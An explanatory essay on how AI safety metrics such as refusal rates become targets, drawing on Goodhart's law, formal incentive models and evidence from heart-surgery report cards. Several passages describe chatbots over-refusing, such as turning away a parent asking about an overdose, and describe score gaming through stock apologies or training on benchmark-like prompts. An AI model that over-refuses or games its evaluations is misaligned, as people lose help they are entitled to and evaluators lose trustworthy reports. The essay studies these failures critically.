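# How AI safety metrics become targets, and whose concerns they leave out

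## What a safety metric is and how it becomes a target

An AI safety metric is a number that people use to describe how safe an AI system is. Examples include the share of harmful requests that a chatbot declines, scores for how toxic a model's replies are, and ratios that compare how often hiring software selects women and men. Developers use these numbers to help decide when a model is ready, and customers, officials and reporters use them to compare systems. Once money, reputation or legal compliance depends on a number, people can often improve the number without improving what it measures, and concerns that have no number may get less attention. This is an old problem that also occurs outside AI, and it is best known as Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once people use it as a target.

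Measurement researchers call the thing a metric is meant to capture its *construct*. Harm to users is a construct that nobody can observe directly during a test, so a tester measures a *proxy*, a quantity that stands in for it. *Construct validity* is how well a score reflects the construct it is supposed to measure. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which lets different people run the same test on different models.

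Getting from a construct to a score in AI safety usually takes more than one step. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a proxy of a proxy, in which testers turn an abstract idea of safety into scenarios or prompts, and then turn the model's replies into a number. The refusal rate, the share of test requests that a model declines to answer, is a good example because almost every step in producing it involves a choice, even though it looks simple.

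### From a worry about harm to a percentage

A safety metric might start from the worry that somebody will ask a chatbot how to hurt people, get usable instructions and act on them. A tester cannot watch what the person does next, so the test covers only the chatbot's reply. That makes it cheap and repeatable. But it does not measure whether the person could have found the same instructions in a library, whether they used them, or who was hurt. It also misses harms that begin with an innocent request, such as bad medical advice.

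SimpleSafetyTests, a benchmark that *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) ran on four models, consists of 100 unsafe requests that a model should decline. Whoever writes such a list decides which dangers count and how the requests are worded. A list of one-off requests leaves out users who build up to an unsafe request over twenty messages. If the list is only in English, it also omits most of the world's languages.

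Filling the language gap takes more than translation. *AfriGuard* (2026), a study of safety and refusal in African languages, had language models write prompts around African scenarios so that human data collectors would see less unsafe material. The initial wording therefore comes from a model rather than a speaker of the language. In a first trial with 50 prompts per language, up to 70% of the judgments on unsafe native-language prompts failed or were blocked, even when the models were explicitly asked to judge. A tester can thus lose most of the data before calculating any rate.

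The scoring rule determines which replies count as refusals. The simplest rule searches for set phrases. *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* (2026) counts a reply as a refusal if it contains at least one phrase from a keyword list. A reply that apologises using a listed phrase and then gives the requested instructions therefore counts as a refusal. The rule also misses replies that talk the person out of the request without using a listed phrase.

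A second language model can act as judge instead, but someone has to write its instructions. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026), the judge must record no refusal if a reply gives any substantive answer, however many warnings surround it. The same rule applies to garbled replies and replies in the wrong language, unless they clearly refuse. This is a defensible reading of "refusal", though a garbled reply is unlikely to help anyone do harm. People also audited 100 replies per language. Such an audit can show whether humans would apply the rule as the judge did, but not whether refusals track harm.

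Such a rule produced misleading results in *Narration-of-Thought*. The paper's automatic classifier gave Anthropic's models low refusal rates on SimpleSafetyTests because it labelled replies "engage" when they steered people towards support resources without plainly refusing. Those replies did not comply with the harmful requests. The paper describes this as a known limitation of the classifier, but a reader who saw only the percentage would have concluded that the models were unsafe.

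Finally the tester divides refusals by prompts. Division gives every prompt the same weight, so a request for an insult counts as much as a request for a weapon, and a rare request counts as much as a common one. Yu and colleagues show what the missing frequencies can hide. They multiply the share of test requests that a model fails to refuse by the share of real queries that fall in the same category:

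estimated exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence in real use

For Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, the benchmark refusal rates were 97.8% for self-harm and 95.1% for hate and toxicity. In a collection of real chats, self-harm queries made up about 5 in 10,000 and hateful or toxic ones about 14 in 10,000, which gives estimated exposures of roughly 1 and 7 unrefused queries per 100,000. Exposure therefore differs about sixfold, although the refusal rates differ by only 2.7 points. These estimates are themselves imperfect because they assume that the model refuses real requests as often as test prompts and that every unrefused reply is harmful.

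A refusal rate on harmful prompts also doesn't show what else the model refuses, so a model that declined everything would score 100%. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) criticizes earlier evaluations for this, and therefore measures harmful compliance together with over-refusal, which means declining harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models* (2026) reports the refusal rate beside a separate count of unsafe replies, to tell whether a model stayed safe by refusing or by giving a harmless answer. Used this way, a high refusal rate is neither good nor bad, but it becomes a goal when somebody attaches a reward to it.

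### How the percentage acquires consequences

Suppose a developer prints "97%" in the report that accompanies a new model and puts the prompts, the judge's instructions and the equal weights in an appendix. The score on its own is *legible*, meaning that outsiders such as managers, funders, officials and reporters can easily grasp it and compare it with others. Different readers can then put different kinds of pressure on the developer over that score.

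A leaderboard ranks models, so every point matters, even when the difference is noise. If the benchmark's 100 prompts were a random sample of harmful requests, a score of 97 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 92% to 99%, and a rival that scored 95 might well refuse more in general. Hand-picked prompts are not a random sample, so the real uncertainty is larger. A rule that the company ships any model that reaches 95% gives its engineers a strong reason to get from 94 to 95 but little reason to go on to 99. A procurement office that copies the threshold into a tender applies it to every supplier.

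Officials who write a required score into law also have to specify how it is calculated, or each firm could choose its own method. That year's prompts and scoring method may then remain in force after they stop being useful. Press coverage affects companies' reputations, but a headline has room only for two companies' names and percentages, not for an explanation of how a classifier treats support resources.

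In all these cases the developer can respond by changing the model or the test. It can change the test by swapping the prompts, rewording the judge's instructions or picking whichever of two benchmarks gives the better score. In first-party evaluation, where a firm tests its own products, the firm controls all of these choices. Changing the model doesn't necessarily make it safer either, since a model that opened every doubtful reply with an apology would satisfy a keyword list.

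### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

People quote three statements for this problem as if they were interchangeable. They come from different fields and make different claims.

Around 1970, Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England, and his colleagues found a fairly stable statistical relation between the amount of money people held, their incomes and interest rates. The Bank used it as one argument for dropping direct controls on bank lending, but the relation broke down within a couple of years. *Whither Now?* (Goodhart, 1997) attributes much of the breakdown to the policy change itself, which encouraged banks to compete for deposits by offering better interest rates. Goodhart was intrigued that, across most developed countries, the relation that failed worst was almost always the one for the definition of money that the central bank had chosen as its indicator. He stated the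 general point in *Problems of monetary management* (Goodhart, 1975), in what he later called a jocular footnote. It holds that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes", in the wording quoted in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), which divides the law into four variants.

Donald Campbell was an American psychologist who worked on evaluating social programmes. His paper *Assessing the impact of planned social change* (1979) argues that the more decision-makers use a social indicator, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more it will distort the process it is meant to monitor. One of his examples was the clearance rate, the share of crimes that a police force solves. Where superiors judged police departments by this rate, a burglar caught in the act could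 get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, including, according to the account Campbell relied on, some he had not committed. This made the clearance rate less accurate and the courts less just.

The sentence that most people now know as Goodhart's law comes from *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern about the auditing of British universities. She wrote that once people turn a measure into a target, it "ceases to be a good measure". Her example was the upper second-class degree. The more everyone expects to get one, the less it distinguishes one student from another.

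The differences matter for refusal rates. On Goodhart's version, models that refused more may once have done less harm, but that correlation may fail when developers start to train for refusal, even if nobody cheats and nothing gets worse. Campbell's version predicts cheating and damage, with testers choosing easy prompts and the model turning away people who ask about sensitive subjects for good reasons. Strathern's example is about whether a measure can still distinguish between the things it measures. If every model scores 99%, the score no longer helps anyone choose between them. Her sentence also makes the strongest claim. Goodhart wrote "tend to" and Campbell "the more", so both allow for targets that do little harm, but Strathern's sentence, read literally, would be refuted by a single target that stayed informative.

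Hoskin (1996), from whom Strathern took the name of the law, also noticed that if measures turn bad by becoming targets, they are not bad in themselves. The refusal rate gives some reason to doubt this. Its missing languages, misfiled replies and equal weights are all there before anyone has a reward to pursue, so removing the reward would not fix them.

### Why measure at all

If a developer says its model is safe but publishes no number, nobody can show otherwise. If it publishes a refusal rate with the prompts and scoring rule, outsiders can rerun the test, object to the prompts or compare two models. The misfiled replies in *Narration-of-Thought* could be found because a rate looked odd and there was a rule to check it against. Similarly, the number of blocked judgments in *AfriGuard* makes a stronger case for work on African languages than a general complaint of neglect could.

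Goodhart and Campbell also still saw uses for numbers. Goodhart did not want policy run solely on a monetary target, but he saw benefits in a numerical forecast of how the money supply should develop, which officials could use as a guide. Campbell wanted more evaluation of public programmes, with outside evaluators to expose abuses. He thought using several imperfect indicators together would ease the problem, though he noted that another scholar doubted this. A fair assessment of a flawed AI safety metric therefore compares it with the unsupported assurances that would replace it.

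### Four claims that need separate evidence

Critics of safety metrics often conflate four problems. *Score inflation* occurs when a score rises more than what it should measure. *Effort substitution* occurs when people shift work from unmeasured tasks to measured ones. *Agenda narrowing* occurs when research or debate is restricted to questions that can be expressed with the available metrics. *Exclusion*, which concerns people more than topics, occurs when the tests and the debate leave out what some groups worry about.

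Any of these can happen without the others. A developer can inflate its refusal rate in an afternoon by adding stock apologies, without taking time from other projects. The rate can also rise alongside a real fall in harm because the company moved engineers over from privacy. Privacy may still be widely discussed at conferences, in which case effort has shifted but the agenda has not narrowed. The agenda can also narrow in a way that affects everyone alike, for instance if researchers stop asking how years of daily conversation with a chatbot affect people. And a group can be left out of a topic at the top of the agenda. Self-harm, for example, is a standard test category, but some people speak languages that none of the prompts use.

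The evidence therefore has to differ too. Some comes from natural experiments, where a rule change attaches consequences to a number in one place or year but not another, so researchers can compare the two.

| Claim | What would count as evidence | Studies that can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Score inflation | The score rises more than a second measure of the same construct that carries no reward, such as fresh prompts or records of actual harm | Experiments that optimise a model for a score; natural experiments in other fields |
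| Effort substitution | Staff, money or time move once the number has consequences, or unmeasured outcomes get worse | Natural experiments; interviews and case studies inside organisations |
| Agenda narrowing | Questions without a metric lose ground over time in papers, tests or public argument | Histories of a field; repeated reviews of benchmarks and company reports |
| Exclusion | Concerns that a group voices are absent from the tests, or the tests work worse for that group | Surveys and interviews with the people affected; audits by group |

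Audits by group need care. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* warns that if a group appears more often in the toxic part of a benchmark, its refusal rate rises for that reason alone. Counts of topics can establish that a concern is absent, but a single count can't show whether the metric pushed the concern out or nobody heeded it before the metric existed. Telling these apart requires a comparison over time, or with a setting where the number carried no reward. Formal models can be used to work out the conditions under which each of the four things should happen, for example when the score measures only part of a job, but not how often any of them does happen.

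## What formal models predict

To build a formal model of a safety metric, a researcher specifies what a developer can do, what a tester can see and what earns a reward, then works out what a self-interested developer would choose. The answer depends entirely on these assumptions, but the researcher has to state them. One-line versions of Goodhart's law leave them out, which obscures the quite different reasons a score can stop reflecting what it is meant to measure.

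### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant describe a regulator who cares about a goal but cannot observe it, and so keeps whatever scores above a cutoff on a metric. A developer choosing between versions of its own chatbot is in the same position. The paper's four variants of Goodhart's law differ in what breaks the link between the goal and the metric.

Random error in a metric is enough to cause *regressional* Goodhart. Suppose a developer trains many versions of a chatbot. Their true refusal rates on harmful requests average 90% and typically differ from that average by 3 points. The developer tests each version on 100 randomly drawn requests, which adds a chance error of about 3 points. On average, half of a version's lead over the 90% average is then luck, so versions that score 96% have a true rate of about 93%. The developer should still pick the top scorer, but should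 not report its score as its true refusal rate. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this variant unavoidable, because every inexact metric contains some error and selecting for high scores also selects for lucky errors.

In *extremal* Goodhart, a relationship that holds in the ordinary range fails at the extremes. One of their examples is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds above its design limit. Among chatbots that refuse between 60% and 90% of harmful requests, those that refuse more may well do less harm. But a chatbot might reach 99.9% only by turning away everyone who mentions an overdose, including a parent whose child has swallowed some pills. This problem would not show up in data from the ordinary range.

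*Causal* Goodhart occurs when the regulator intervenes and the intervention breaks the link between the metric and the goal. A developer might notice that replies that open with an apology rarely contain dangerous instructions, conclude in good faith that apologising makes replies safer, and train its chatbot to apologise more. This raises a refusal rate based on keywords but does nothing about the dangerous instructions, because the apologies were only a by-product of refusing.

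*Adversarial* Goodhart involves a second party with its own goals. If a procurement office demands 95% on a named benchmark, a supplier can train its chatbot on prompts that closely resemble those in the benchmark. Manheim and Garrabrant have a separate category for cases where the regulator's own reward creates the problem. They name it after a supposed episode in colonial India where a bounty on dead cobras led people to breed cobras.

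These distinctions matter because the remedies differ. Using more prompts reduces random error but does not stop a supplier from training on them. Keeping the prompts secret makes such training harder, but it doesn't help a developer who mistakenly relies on apologies and needs an experiment to discover the mistake. Several variants often occur together, and the classification doesn't show how large each one is. It also covers only one metric and one goal, so it cannot describe how effort moves from one concern to another.

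### Rewarding one part of a job

The standard economic treatment of that problem comes from work on employment contracts. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies a principal, such as an employer, who pays an agent to do several things but can measure only some of them. One example is the dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills on the test. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis, a reward both makes people work harder and directs their attention among their tasks.

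In a simplified numerical example, a developer has 10 units of effort to spend on safety. It puts *m* units into work that a published score measures, such as refusing harmful requests in English, and *u* units into work that no score measures, such as addressing how months of conversation affect lonely users. Society values the result at √m + √u, so each additional unit of either kind of work adds less than the one before. The published score is √m.

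A developer that gives both kinds of work equal weight spends 5 units of effort on each, for a total value of 4.47. If customers and reporters look at the score, and this makes it worth three times as much to the developer, the developer maximises 3√m + √u instead. It moves effort to measured work until the last unit adds the same amount on both sides, which happens at 9 units of measured work and 1 unit of unmeasured work. The table shows other weights for comparison.

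| Weight on the score | Measured effort *m* | Unmeasured effort *u* | Published score √m | Value to those who depend on *u* | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 2.83 | 1.41 | 4.24 |
| 3 | 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 3.15 | 0.31 | 3.46 |

With the triple weight, the score rises by a third while total value falls by about a tenth. The people who depend on the unmeasured work lose more than half of what they had. These losses come from effort substitution, without score inflation. The chatbot does refuse harmful English requests better than before, so an audit of the score would find nothing wrong.

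A defender of metrics would object that the example fixes the budget at 10 units, when public scores may persuade a company to spend more on safety overall. If the developer keeps the nine-to-one split but raises its budget to 12.5 units, total value returns to 4.47, so a quarter more effort makes up society's loss. The people who depend on *u* would still have only half of what they started with, and the budget would have to reach 50 units to return them to 2.24. A defender and a critic of the same metric can therefore agree on every number and still disagree about whether it did any good, because the defender looks at the total and the critic looks at who gets it.

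Holmstrom and Milgrom let total effort vary and ask how strongly the principal should reward the measured task. For an agent who does not mind risk, and when the other task cannot be measured at all, their formula amounts to this:

best reward = value of one more unit of measured work − value of the unmeasured work it displaces

If every hour spent on refusals takes an hour from equally valuable work on lonely users, the best reward for refusal work is zero. But sometimes the two kinds of work help each other. For example, software that searches chat logs for harmful replies might make it easier to study both refusals and slow-building harm. Then nothing is displaced, and the principal should reward the measured work more strongly than its own value would justify. In this theory, the value of a safety metric therefore depends on whether measured and unmeasured safety work compete for the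 same people and hours, which an outsider could find out by looking at a company's staffing.

It can also be best to offer no performance reward at all. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a builder whose punctuality the customer can measure but whose care and attention to detail the customer cannot. If the job is worthless without that care, the best contract pays a flat fee. This result assumes that the builder likes the work up to a point and will divide that effort as the customer asks. Any bonus for punctuality would lead the builder to put all of that effort into punctuality. The equivalent assumption about AI developers is that they would do a reasonable amount of unmeasured safety work if nobody scored them. People who distrust the companies reject this assumption, and for a company that would otherwise do no safety work, even a badly incomplete score is an improvement.

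Another remedy in the same theory is to give the tasks that are easy to measure to one worker and the rest to another, and to attach strong rewards only to the measurable work. An AI company could have one team work on refusals and another on long-term effects on users. The second team would then have no strong bonus drawing it away from long-term effects. But if the company's income depends on the published score, its managers would still have a reason to move staff to the team that produces it.

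### Leaving something out of an objective

The agent in these models can also be an AI system. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes choosing a reward function for such a system as closely related to the employer's problem, since in both cases the agent optimises a measurable proxy that differs from what the principal wants. But software may optimise the proxy much further than a teacher or a builder would.

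*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models what happens as a machine keeps optimizing an objective that includes only some of the attributes of the world people care about. More of any attribute is better, but resources are limited, so increasing one eventually means reducing another. In the paper's example, the designers of a system that recommends content care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The value of an outcome is the sum of the four attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100.

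Total value is highest, at 20, when each attribute is 5. If the objective includes only revenue and engagement quality, the machine raises each of these to about 7.1 and lets the other two, diversity and well-being, fall to zero, for a total of 14.1. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's simulation, which starts with a ranking that is strong on those last two attributes, total value rises, levels off and then falls, while the proxy keeps rising.

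Their main theorem concerns far greater losses. Name any level of value, however low. A machine that fully optimises an incomplete objective will end at or below that level, whichever attributes the objective mentions, provided that at least one omitted attribute can get bad enough. Besides the rule that more is always better, the theorem needs three conditions:

- Pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or bad. (The technical term is compactness. Returns that diminish towards zero, as in the square-root example, are one way to get it.)
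- The omitted attribute must have a low enough floor.
- The machine must carry the optimisation all the way to the end.

In the worked example above, unmeasured effort cannot go below zero, so total value never drops below 3.16 however hard the developer optimises the score. The theorem's losses, by contrast, require an attribute that can keep getting worse, such as the number of people a system harms. The theorem also assumes complete optimisation, which is doubtful for companies. A developer runs out of time and money, and may stop while the score and total value are still rising together. The theorem does not show how close any actual company is to complete optimisation.

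Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove some more hopeful results. If the machine holds every omitted attribute constant, gains in the proxy are real gains. If people regularly replace the objective with one that includes whatever they currently care about most, and the machine wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough, each step brings an improvement. For safety metrics, the second result is an argument for retiring benchmarks and changing their weights as conditions change. But the model assumes that the person updating the objective can see the state of every attribute, including those the objective leaves out, whereas testers cannot add a problem to a benchmark if they have never heard of it.

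### Hidden and random tests

*Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from that difficulty. It models a game between a tester, who wants AI models to perform well on everything that matters to society, and a developer, who wants a high score. Each task in a large collection has a weight for its social relevance, such as how often people run into it. The tester and the developer each know some of the tasks, and the two sets may overlap only partly. The tester announces the rules, the developer builds its model, and then the test takes place.

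If the tester publishes a fixed set of tasks, the developer gains nothing from working on any other task. Truong and colleagues prove that when the tester's tasks do not cover everything, no fixed published set can guarantee the best outcome for society. They prove this by constructing a case in which the test omits one enormously important task, and the model with the highest score is not the best at that task. A particular published test might still work well if skill at its tasks carries over to the ones it omits, but the tester can't rely on that or check it for tasks it does not know about.

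Their alternative is to choose the task at random after the developer has committed itself. The developer then has to prepare for whatever it thinks might come up, so the method works partly because the developer can overestimate what the tester is able to check. Suppose the tester has only English prompts, but the developer knows that its chatbot behaves badly in Swahili and suspects the tester might know this too. The developer could safely ignore Swahili if the test were published, but a hidden test gives it a reason to fix the problem, even though the tester could never have detected it.

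It follows that the outcome depends on what the developer *believes* about the test. Truong and colleagues put a limit on how far society can fall short of the best outcome:

shortfall ≤ 4 × B × gap

Here B is the most that the choice of AI model can change performance on any one task. The gap is half the sum of the differences between each task's true social relevance and the probability the developer assigns to it. Suppose the true social relevance is 50% for English requests, 30% for other languages and 20% for long conversations, while the developer assigns them 60%, 25% and 15%. The differences are 10, 5 and 5 percentage points, so the gap is 0.1 and society loses at most 0.4 times B. If the developer's probabilities match social relevance, society loses nothing.

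That guarantee is loose. The shortfall can never exceed B anyway, so the formula gives no information once the gap reaches a quarter. This is a serious problem for concerns that neither the tester nor the developer knows about, such as those of people neither has listened to. A hidden test can make a developer act on what it privately knows, but the developer assigns these concerns no probability, so the test directs no effort towards them and their whole social weight goes into the gap. If they make up a quarter of what matters to users, the formula guarantees nothing.

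Repetition weakens the method further, because each round reveals something about the test. A developer that has seen many of its tasks learns what the tester tends to ask and can specialise again. For a developer whose beliefs start out correct, the limit on the shortfall after several rounds is:

shortfall ≤ 4 × B × tasks seen ÷ (tasks seen + all tasks)

With 400 tasks in total and 20 revealed each month, the guarantee is gone by the seventh month. The tester could reveal fewer, but then the score becomes noisy. Truong and colleagues offer a rule of thumb for balancing the two problems. By their formula, a tester that has 400 pass-or-fail prompts and revises a tenth of its test each round should reveal three or four prompts at a time. The standard error of a score from four prompts can be as high as 25 percentage points, so the test that best preserves the developer's incentives would be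 nearly useless to a customer comparing two products.

These are upper limits on the damage, which may be much smaller in practice. Truong and colleagues also ran a simulation based on 48 AI models' answers to MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of general knowledge and reasoning. The loss from leakage over 200 rounds was only a few thousandths, on a scale where overall performance was roughly between a quarter and a half. But the simulation included only eight underlying skills and no safety questions, so it provides little evidence about how much leakage would matter for a safety test.

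Leakage does less harm if the tester keeps correcting the test. Truong and colleagues suggest that testers look for gaps through incident reports and audits, and they sketch a version in which users complain about failures and the tester adds similar tasks. If users come across all kinds of tasks equally often and complain more about worse failures, as the sketch assumes, the tests gradually move towards what matters to society. But people who gave up on a chatbot because it handles their language badly won't be around to complain, and others may not know where to complain. The correction would then drift towards the concerns of those who do. Correction is also slow in practice. HELM, a large collection of benchmarks for language models, added only about 20 in five years.

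Keeping a benchmark private also makes it harder for outsiders to audit it or hold anybody accountable for it, as Truong and colleagues acknowledge. For example, outsiders who can't read the prompts can't point out if they are all in English. For groups that the test already leaves out, secrecy could do more harm than good. One compromise would be to publish retired prompts, along with a list of the languages and types of harm that the current test covers. That would reveal some of the information the developer wants, but it would also give critics something to examine.

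### When a target stays useful

In formal models, a measure that becomes a target can remain a good one, contrary to Strathern's wording. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) treats a score as the true goal plus an error, and examines what happens as selection narrows to an ever smaller share of top scorers. The result depends on the *tail* of the error, meaning how often very large errors occur.

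When both the goal and the error follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), very large errors are extremely rare. A higher score then always means a better result on average, and a fixed fraction of each additional point reflects real improvement. This was the case for the developer whose top scorers had a true rate of 93% instead of 96%. As the group of top scorers gets smaller, the correlation between score and goal within it shrinks towards zero, but very slowly.

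With somewhat larger errors, stricter selection eventually stops helping but does no harm. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's cases, true quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the error follows an exponential distribution, which has a thicker tail than the bell curve. If the errors average 0.1, the top 10%, top 1% and top 0.01% of scorers all have an average true quality of 0.90. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this a weak Goodhart effect.

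The strong effect, in which further selection makes things worse, can occur when huge errors are fairly common and the goal varies less widely. Candidates that only just clear a high cutoff probably needed both real quality and a helpful error. Those with the most extreme scores got there through a huge error alone, so their quality is only average. Selecting only these candidates therefore loses much of the benefit of a moderate cutoff. Even then, if the errors are independent of the goal, choosing by score is no worse on average than choosing at random, because a better candidate is always at least as likely to pass as a worse one. Choosing by score can do worse than chance only if the errors are larger for bad candidates than for good ones. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an example of this in which the expected result gets worse without limit.

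How selectively a score can be used depends heavily on how its errors are distributed. A correlation of 0.99 with the goal is far higher than any safety benchmark is likely to achieve. Even at that level, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that with thick-tailed errors, selecting fewer than the top 14% of candidates can be counterproductive, and that safely selecting the top 1% would take a correlation of 0.99995. With normal errors, their approximation allows a score with a 0.99 correlation to select down to about one candidate in 50 billion before the correlation among those selected becomes a concern. A high correlation in ordinary use therefore gives little assurance without knowing what the largest errors look like.

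*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends this work to errors that are not independent of the goal. According to Maier, Maier and David's *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), the combined results show that optimisation remains useful when the goal has a thicker tail than the error. In AI safety, this condition would hold if a few methods made systems much safer while scoring errors stayed modest. An outstanding score would then usually reflect an outstanding method.

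Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can write down the true goal of a general-purpose AI system, so nobody can know the tail of the error or find the turning point in advance. Because a system can fail in so many ways that the proxy does not measure, they consider the strong effect a plausible default and call for a limit on how far developers optimise. The premise seems right, but the conclusion goes further than it needs to. Not knowing the tail is a reason for caution, but it does not make a thick tail likely. Developers can also check for problems during optimisation by comparing the score with results on fresh prompts or with records of actual harm.

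The same metric may also have different error tails in different uses. When a customer compares five finished chatbots by refusal rate, the errors are mostly scattered replies that the scoring rule misclassified, and many of these cancel out. When a developer trains a chatbot directly against the scoring rule, training searches a vast number of possible behaviours, one of which may be a trick that satisfies the rule on every prompt. Such a trick is a single very large error, although a percentage cannot exceed 100, so results about unlimited errors apply to it only by analogy. A refusal rate could therefore be a reasonable guide for the customer but a bad target for the developer.

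### What the formal models leave open

The models show which quantities matter, but not their values. In the worked example, the people who depend on unmeasured work lose 55% when the weight on the score triples. That figure assumes that value rises with the square root of effort, which is a convenient choice and not a finding about AI companies. Other powers are equally valid mathematically and give very different results. If returns diminish faster, with a power of 0.2, they lose only 17%. If returns barely diminish, with a power of 0.9, they lose almost everything, while total value falls by just 7%.

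Evidence that people behave as if a theory were true is not conclusive either. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that managers of company-owned fast-food restaurants typically received no bonus for sales or profits, while franchisees, who own their restaurants, kept at least 90% of their sales revenue. This is consistent with employers avoiding strong rewards that might lead a manager to neglect the long-term value of the business, but it doesn't show how much neglect a bonus would have caused.

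The missing values for safety metrics include how much a published score is worth to a developer, how easily its staff can move between measured and unmeasured work, and whether publicity increases the total budget. Estimating them requires observing what happens to unmeasured work when a metric suddenly starts to matter.

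## Evidence from medicine, car safety and schools

Three American scoring schemes come close to allowing that. New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart surgery in the early 1990s, an insurer-funded institute introduced a new crash test in 2012, and in 1996 and again in 2002 Chicago's schools came under pressure to raise pass rates. Each scheme began on a known date and gave some people's safety or progress more weight than others', so researchers could compare results before and after that date, and between those given more weight and those given less.

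### Death rates for heart surgeons

In December 1990, New York's health department published each hospital's death rate for coronary artery bypass surgery, which routes blood around blocked heart arteries. It added rates for individual surgeons in 1992, and Pennsylvania published both hospital and surgeon death rates later that year. Supporters of these "report cards" hoped they would steer patients to the best surgeons and push the others to improve.

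The states adjusted the death rates for how ill the patients were, so that surgeons would not look bad for taking hard cases. But the adjustment could use only what the records contained, and a surgeon who has examined a patient knows more. Suppose the records show only that a patient has diabetes, and the state expects 5% of diabetic patients to die. The surgeon can tell mild cases, with a true risk of 3%, from severe ones, with a risk of 7%. A surgeon who operates on 100 mild cases loses three patients where the state expects five, and so appears 40% better without operating any better.

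Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, looked for this kind of selection in the records of Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans. They compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania between 1987 and 1994 with changes in other states, a design known as difference-in-differences. They estimated how ill patients were from the cost of each patient's hospital care in the year before admission. Between 1990 and 1994, the average cost fell by 7% among bypass patients in the two report-card states and stayed level elsewhere. After allowing for other differences between states and hospitals, they put the relative decline at roughly 4% to 5%.

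Dranove and colleagues found no such decline among heart attack patients. A heart attack is an emergency, so hospitals have little control over which patients arrive, whereas surgeons plan most bypass operations in advance and can turn people down. They therefore followed about 1.77 million heart attack patients for a year, whether or not the patients had an operation. Healthier patients, meaning those who had not been in hospital the year before, had more bypass operations once the report cards came out. Sicker patients had about as many as before, but their rate of angioplasty, which opens a blocked artery with a small balloon, fell by 1.5 to 1.7 percentage points from a base of 8.8%.

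The sicker patients also did worse afterwards. The share who returned to hospital with heart failure rose by about 2 percentage points, from a base of 9.4%, and repeat heart attacks rose by about half a point, from a base of 5.5%. Deaths among them rose in one version of the analysis but not in another. Healthier patients had slightly fewer readmissions for heart failure. The rise in heart failure among the sicker patients is larger than the fall in angioplasty, so lost procedures can't fully explain it. Dranove and colleagues suggest that hospitals generally became more cautious about invasive treatment and slower to start it.

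Earlier researchers had reached the opposite conclusion. Hannan and colleagues (1994) and Peterson and colleagues (1998), whose work Dranove and colleagues review, credited New York's report card with large improvements in care, but they studied only patients who had the operation. When Dranove and colleagues limited their own data in the same way, they too found an improvement, as the share of bypass patients who died within a year fell by about one percentage point. They think the death rate fell because surgeons were operating on healthier people. If so, this was score inflation, and detecting it required also counting patients who did not have the operation.

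Selection may not account for all of the fall, which stays at about one point even after adjusting for whether patients had been in hospital the year before. Either surgeons selected on signs that this adjustment missed, or they also got better at the operation. Some evidence supports the second explanation. Dranove and colleagues cite studies in which poorly rated hospitals changed how they treated patients and highly rated ones gained market share. In their own data, teaching hospitals took on more of the sickest heart attack patients, which is what a useful report card should achieve. Only about a quarter of older bypass patients had had a heart attack, so a study of heart attack patients could miss benefits to the rest.

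The evidence that surgeons avoided risky patients is stronger than the evidence that the report cards did harm overall. The evidence of overall harm comes from two states and at most four years. In survey results quoted by the blog Healthcare Economist, 63% of heart surgeons in Pennsylvania said they were reluctant to operate on high-risk patients, and 67% of those in New York said they had refused at least one such patient in the previous year.

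A surgeon who is unsure of a patient's risk may also guess it from the patient's race. Werner, Asch and Polsky (2005), in *Racial profiling*, compared the treatment of heart attack patients in New York and other states before and after New York's first report card. White patients were already more likely than black and Hispanic patients to have a bypass, and this gap widened in New York immediately after publication but did not change significantly elsewhere. The gaps in angioplasty and in catheterization, a diagnostic examination of the arteries, did not widen relative to the other states. Since the report card covered only bypass surgery, this pattern suggests that the published score caused the bypass gap to widen.

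*Quality report cards, selection of cardiac surgeons, and racial disparities* (2005) reports a more favourable result. After New York published its scores, they directly influenced which surgeon a patient went to, and the effect was as strong for black patients as for white ones. This is compatible with the result from Werner and colleagues, because the 2005 study covers only patients who had the operation, while Werner and colleagues also counted those who did not.

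The racial gap later returned to about its earlier size, but this doesn't show that anyone had repaired the measure. Surgeons might, for example, have learned that they had overestimated the risk. Drawing on their own method, Dranove and colleagues proposed repairing the measure by publishing outcomes for everyone with an illness instead of everyone who has an operation. California and Wisconsin published death rates by illness. Dranove and colleagues found no robust sign of selection there, and heart failure among heart attack patients fell by 0.6 points. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because those states used cruder records and California's scheme took effect only in the last year of the data.

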